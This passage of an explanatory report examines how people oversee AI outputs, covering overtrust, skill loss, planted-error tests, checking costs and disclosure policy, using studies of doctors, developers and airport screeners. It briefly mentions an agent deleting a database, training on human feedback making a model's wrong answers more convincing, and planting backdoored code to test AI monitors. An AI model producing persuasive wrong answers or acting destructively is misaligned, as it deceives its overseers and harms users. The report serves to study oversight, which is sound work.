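
In a survey of 380 law students in India, reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), students who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. They had seen the failure themselves and knew what to look for, whereas a developer who has only read about an agent deleting a database may not know which command to worry about.

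Personal habits seem to matter as well. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as planning, testing and writing documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 28 percent of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2 percent. If developers had agreed on which tasks agents do reliably, the kind of work should have mattered more. But the other 70 percent was unexplained, and some of it may come from developers trusting agents with different tasks.

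Developers' answers about what would make them give agents more freedom also suggest that reliability is only part of the explanation. Of 175 answers, 66 percent mentioned more reliable work, but 59 percent mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. In the checking model, limits and the ability to undo mistakes reduce L, the cost of an error, while a clearer view raises k, the rate at which checking finds errors. People can therefore have good reasons to give an agent more freedom even if they think it makes as many mistakes as before.

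### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on automation and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators get less practice as machines take over more of the work, so they are badly prepared when a machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents. Constant requests for approval wear down people's attention, and people who stop doing a task themselves gradually lose the skill to judge it.

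Losing skill is different from overtrusting a system. A developer might know exactly how often an agent makes mistakes but no longer be able to spot them. In the checking model, k falls while b stays accurate, so more errors go undetected.

The review also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would give users even less reason to look closely. This is a hypothesis, but in the experiment described earlier, training on human feedback similarly made a model's wrong answers more convincing.

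Evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than evidence for inattention. Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from older kinds of automation, people's own accounts, and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on these effects in workplaces that use agents.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to follow and authorize as they happen. Agents are also changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Anthropic's data would support the objection if experienced users interrupt more because they have learned when an agent needs help, but the data do not show whether the interruptions were well timed.

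### How doctors check AI drafts

Researchers in medicine have measured checking more directly by planting errors in work that doctors review. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies.

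The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to Epocrates, and between 13 and 15 of them did not adequately correct the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75 percent of them considered the drafts safe.

This study's result looks more like overtrust than Anthropic's does, because the researchers asked the physicians what they thought of the drafts. The rarity of errors is a less likely explanation here, since more than a fifth of the drafts contained one. But the patients were fictitious, so the physicians, like Anthropic's testers, had less reason to be careful than they would at work.

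Doctors in real clinics differ in how much they edit AI drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a system that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors left 15 percent of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one doctor to 69.3 percent for another. Some of the unchanged notes may have needed no correction, so light editing doesn't establish how carefully a doctor read the drafts. Biro and colleagues could learn more from unchanged drafts because they knew which ones contained errors.

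## Ways to bring oversight into line with actual reliability

The right remedy depends on whether people check too little because they overestimate the system's reliability, because checking takes more effort than it seems worth, or because they can no longer do it well. Three quarters of the physicians who reviewed AI drafts considered the drafts safe, so telling them the actual error rate might have made them more careful. That information might have made little difference to Anthropic's testers, who lost nothing by approving a dangerous command.

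### Correcting the belief

The most direct way to correct a belief about a system is to show people how its answers turn out. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI system's prediction. Some also saw which factors had influenced the prediction, some learned afterward what the couple had decided, and some got both.

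The researchers measured trust by how far people moved their estimates toward the AI's prediction. Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees a prediction of 80 percent and settles on 60 has moved halfway. Feedback increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations had a smaller and less reliable effect. Feedback also made people's final estimates more accurate, by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, though the second gain could be due to chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy.

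Feedback raised trust because the AI was usually better than the participants, who had been relying on it too little. If people overrate a system, feedback should lower their trust, but only if they see enough failures. People can learn almost nothing about a 1 percent error rate from a dozen outcomes, and in many jobs they learn the outcome years later or never. Participants also reacted to single failures. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, they followed it less on the next couple of estimates, and the first of these tended to be less accurate.

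Correcting a system's mistakes can lower people's estimates of its accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an experiment in which some people adjusted the boxes that a system had drawn around objects in photographs, while others only marked its answers right or wrong. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the system was less accurate, although it was equally accurate for both groups. The effect disappeared in a text task where the right correction was partly a matter of opinion. A reviewer who spends all day fixing factual errors may therefore underrate the system, though in the checking model this is less harmful than overrating it.

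An accuracy figure is more useful when it applies to the case the user is judging. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge from personal details whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The study's AI was right in 80 percent of the cases.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
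| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The overall figure gave participants no reason to treat one prediction differently from another, but they could use the other figures to judge which predictions to doubt.

But the researchers chose the cases so that the confidence and accuracy figures were suitably low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, people who saw either figure followed the AI's wrong predictions less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. Displaying uncertainty can therefore do harm if a system is often confident when it is wrong.

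The checking model gives an idea of how much time more detailed accuracy figures could save. In the earlier example, the system is right 99 percent of the time on nine tenths of the work and 59 percent of the time on the rest. A user who knows only its average accuracy of 95 percent checks every draft for 8 minutes, and errors remain in 1 percent of drafts. A user who knows both figures, and can tell the two kinds of work apart, doesn't check the easy drafts and checks each hard one for almost 19 minutes. Errors still remain in 1 percent of all drafts, but the average checking time falls to less than 2 minutes per draft.

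A general notice that AI can make mistakes contains no such information. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found high awareness of AI mistakes among 1,503 Americans, so the notice would be news to few users. It may still work as a reminder. According to the research review in *PaperTrail*, simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective. Marking the words a model is unsure of reduces overreliance, but it often slows people down and does not consistently help them rely on the right answers.

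Published incident reports show users what kind of error to look for, but not how common it is, as the count of invented court citations illustrated. Audits of random samples can estimate the error rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in samples of AI-generated research work, including each defect's severity, how long it took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work. The delay matters because recent work will look better than it is if many defects surface only after months.

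Users can also pool their audit results. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes roughly 300 audits without finding an error. Thirty users could reach that number by auditing ten random drafts each, if they do similar work and use the same version of the system.

### When trust falls but behavior does not change

Correcting a belief may not be enough. *PaperTrail* describes an interface that splits an AI system's answer into claims, matches each one to evidence in the source documents, and flags unsupported claims and relevant points the answer left out. In the experiment, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with this interface and one with ordinary source links.

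Participants trusted the AI less on average with the new interface (3.68 out of 7) than with ordinary links (4.22), but they kept about as much of its wording in both cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with the new interface and 0.73 with ordinary links.

The main reason seems to have been lack of time, which more than half of the participants mentioned. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." In the checking model, a user's belief determines how long they check only if they are free to choose, so making them more suspicious doesn't increase checking when the deadline is already too short.

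The interface may also have made checking harder. Participants rated it less usable than ordinary links, and some found it cluttered.

However, the measure of reliance gives the same score to someone who checks a sentence and leaves it alone because it is correct as to someone who never checks it. One participant made no edits but questioned the AI to verify its claims. The new interface could therefore have increased checking without increasing editing, and with 26 participants the study could easily have missed a modest change in either.

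### Planted errors

If real failures are too rare to keep people alert, an organization can add artificial ones. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray image again with the artificial threat removed.

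*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the artificial threats had almost 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

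The scores therefore help identify which screeners are good at finding real threats, but they overstate how good those screeners are. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests, a lower rate than for the artificial threats. Their scores on the artificial threats also rose over the four years, either because they had become better at the job or because they had begun to recognize the images. The airport replaced as little as a tenth of the images each year.

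Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested whether screeners were spotting projected threats because they looked fake. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that without these images the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. A larger problem was that the system often put threats in nearly empty bags or trays, where they were easy to find, while a real attacker would presumably choose a full bag. Leaving out these easy cases lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

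The feedback may also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious image is not a test may assume the bag is safe. Covert tests help with this because the threat is real.

Every screener in these data saw artificial threats, so the data cannot show whether the threats made anyone more careful. Laboratory studies suggest they can. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that adding known targets, with feedback, reliably reduced misses of rare ones, apparently because targets then seemed more common. The planted targets probably have to resemble the real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven ways to reduce such misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also led to more false alarms. In *Comparing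 Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people examine each image, though that is a demanding standard.

Planted errors work partly by making errors seem more common than they are, so they do not make people calibrated and can lead to wasteful checking. In the checking model, a user whose system has an error rate of 0.5 percent does not check. Suppose an employer plants errors in another 3 percent of drafts and makes missing one as costly to the user as missing a real one. The user then checks every draft for about 6 minutes, and the share of drafts with an undetected real error falls from 0.5 to 0.14 percent. The extra time is worth it only if a real error costs more than about $1,750 in total, three and a half times the $500 in the example.

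Planted errors can also be used to estimate the actual error rate. If a user finds errors in 3 percent of drafts and catches 60 percent of planted errors, the actual rate is probably about 5 percent (3 divided by 0.6). This correction can break the loop in which people check less, find fewer errors, and so check even less. But it underestimates the error rate if planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. If the user catches only 30 percent of real errors, the actual rate is 10 percent.

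*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for companies whose AI agents do much of their work. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that both its AI monitors and its staff missed. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for scientific work, in which people establish the right answer independently, introduce one known error and recompute the results from the original inputs. Neither proposal is evidence that such tests make people more careful. Whoever plants a flaw must also remove it if nobody notices.

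### Making checking cheaper or compulsory

People find more errors per minute when an output is easy to verify. The maze experiments support this, but *PaperTrail* shows that providing more evidence can also give people more to read. *PaperTrail* suggests showing simple source links by default and the full evidence only for difficult questions, but it does not test this design.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an AI agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors, and that developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. They conclude that people need to supervise agents as they work, which takes more effort than checking a finished document.

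Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they can look more closely where the two disagree. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

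People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled about its reliability. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiments, everyone made a first prediction, yet how often the model agreed with them still affected how much they relied on it. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the task without AI. An organization could limit the extra time by requiring it for a random tenth of cases, which would also give staff some practice.

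Control is the only one of Hedlund's four conditions for compensation that a rule can change directly. A driver cannot respond to better brakes by speeding if the car has a speed limiter, and a lawyer cannot respond to a better AI system by not checking citations if the firm requires a record that someone opened each one. The rule has to restrict something that matters, because people can click a required "approve" button without paying attention.

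Even a good rule cannot guarantee attention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. An employer can provide the power and the information, but if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks control over their own actions.

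Sampled audits let people choose how to check, but make them more likely to be penalized for errors they miss. In the earlier example, a user bore only $100 of a $500 loss and therefore checked too little. If auditors thoroughly examined a random tenth of finished drafts, the penalty for each missed error they found would have to be $4,000 to raise the user's expected loss to $500. Erev and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a rare penalty would work badly, however large. Auditors might do better to look at most drafts for signs that the user did the required checks, with small consequences for skipping them.

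Audits can also catch problems that no individual reviewer would see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs as they appear from monitoring a system over days or weeks, which may reveal a slow decline in its accuracy.

### Keeping the ability to check

These measures help only if the person checking can still recognize an error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization whose staff check work with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The staff's skill fades unless they practice or train, and both cost money.

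The model uses a standard measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct work:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who catches half of the errors while wrongly flagging 5 percent of correct work has a d′ of 1.645. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squares add up:

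d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

In one of Gan and Gan's examples, basic evidence contributes 0.25 to the square of d′, human skill contributes 2.46 and the checker contributes 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is 2.99 and people catch 91 percent of errors. Without the checker, the total is 2.71 and they catch 50 percent.

A better checker makes additional skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organization pays for less practice. The table compares three organizations that each minimize total expected costs. In all three, the checker wrongly flags 5 percent of correct work.

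| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organizations in this model are not complacent, since they bear all the harm from missed errors and foresee the loss of skill. Over the long run, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. Accepting the loss of skill is therefore sensible if only average results matter, but dangerous if a single bad period could be disastrous or an attacker could wait for the checker to fail.

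Training that starts after a failure does not help right away. If skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an organization must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs (1 divided by 0.9³). It can partly make up for lost skill by flagging more work. In the example with the best checker, accepting false alarms on 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent raises the share of errors caught at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

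These numbers come from a simulation, and the result could differ where human skill and the checker make each other more useful. The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. The doctors may have lost skill, but the drop could also be due to changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort.

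Gan and Gan suggest that organizations set a minimum share of errors that staff must be able to catch unaided, and test staff regularly with planted errors. Staff would also do a minimum amount of checking without automation, and anyone who fell short would work under supervision until they caught up. Nuclear regulation already works much like this. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and must take an operating test every year.

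The tests would have to be fairly large. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, an organization could distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90 percent, but it could not detect the skill lost in a single period. The organization would also need to record how much people practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

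### Whether to tell people about an improvement

If people respond to the safety they perceive, an improvement that nobody notices brings its full safety benefit, but it can also leave people checking more than is worthwhile. In the earlier example, where the error rate fell from 10 to 2 percent, a user who did not notice the change did extra checking that cost twice as much as it saved.

The balance changes when errors also hurt other people. Suppose each escaped error costs the user $500 and outsiders another $500. The table compares three policies after the improvement.

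| Policy | Minutes of checking | Drafts with an escaped error | Total cost per draft, including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the improvement | 11.5 | 0.2% | $13.5 |
| Disclose it and let the user decide | 3.5 | 1% | $13.5 |
| Disclose it and require 7 minutes of checking | 7 | 0.5% | $11.9 |

Hiding the improvement is now no worse than disclosing it and letting the user decide, and would be the better choice if outsiders lost more than about $500. Disclosing it and requiring a fixed precaution is better than either, because the requirement can reflect the new error rate and the harm to outsiders, whereas secrecy keeps people checking for as long as the old error rate justified.

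Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A user who keeps checking for 11.5 minutes will find errors in 1.8 percent of drafts instead of 9 percent, and will eventually notice the difference. Users who learn that a developer has understated a system's reliability have less reason to believe the developer's next warning. Users who never get accurate figures also cannot choose the better of two systems or tell when a new version is worse. Not advertising an improvement is different from hiding it, though. The beam inside a car door could go unnoticed without carmakers deceiving anyone.

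The case for fixed precautions is strongest when the people who decide how much to check do not bear most of the harm. In Gan and Gan's example with the intermediate checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker fails, staff at the first organization catch 23 percent of errors, compared with 50 percent at the second. Making the first organization liable for the full loss would remove this reason to keep less skill, but it still might not keep enough for a rare emergency. A fixed minimum also avoids the need to estimate how likely the emergency is.

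A fixed precaution can stay in place after it has stopped being worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the required 7 minutes in the example would cost $7 per draft and prevent less than $1 of harm. Regulators and employers therefore need a way to decide when to relax a rule without relying on users' impressions of the system's reliability. If each error causes a total loss of $1,000, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that threshold, independent auditors would have to examine about 600 randomly chosen drafts thoroughly and find no errors.
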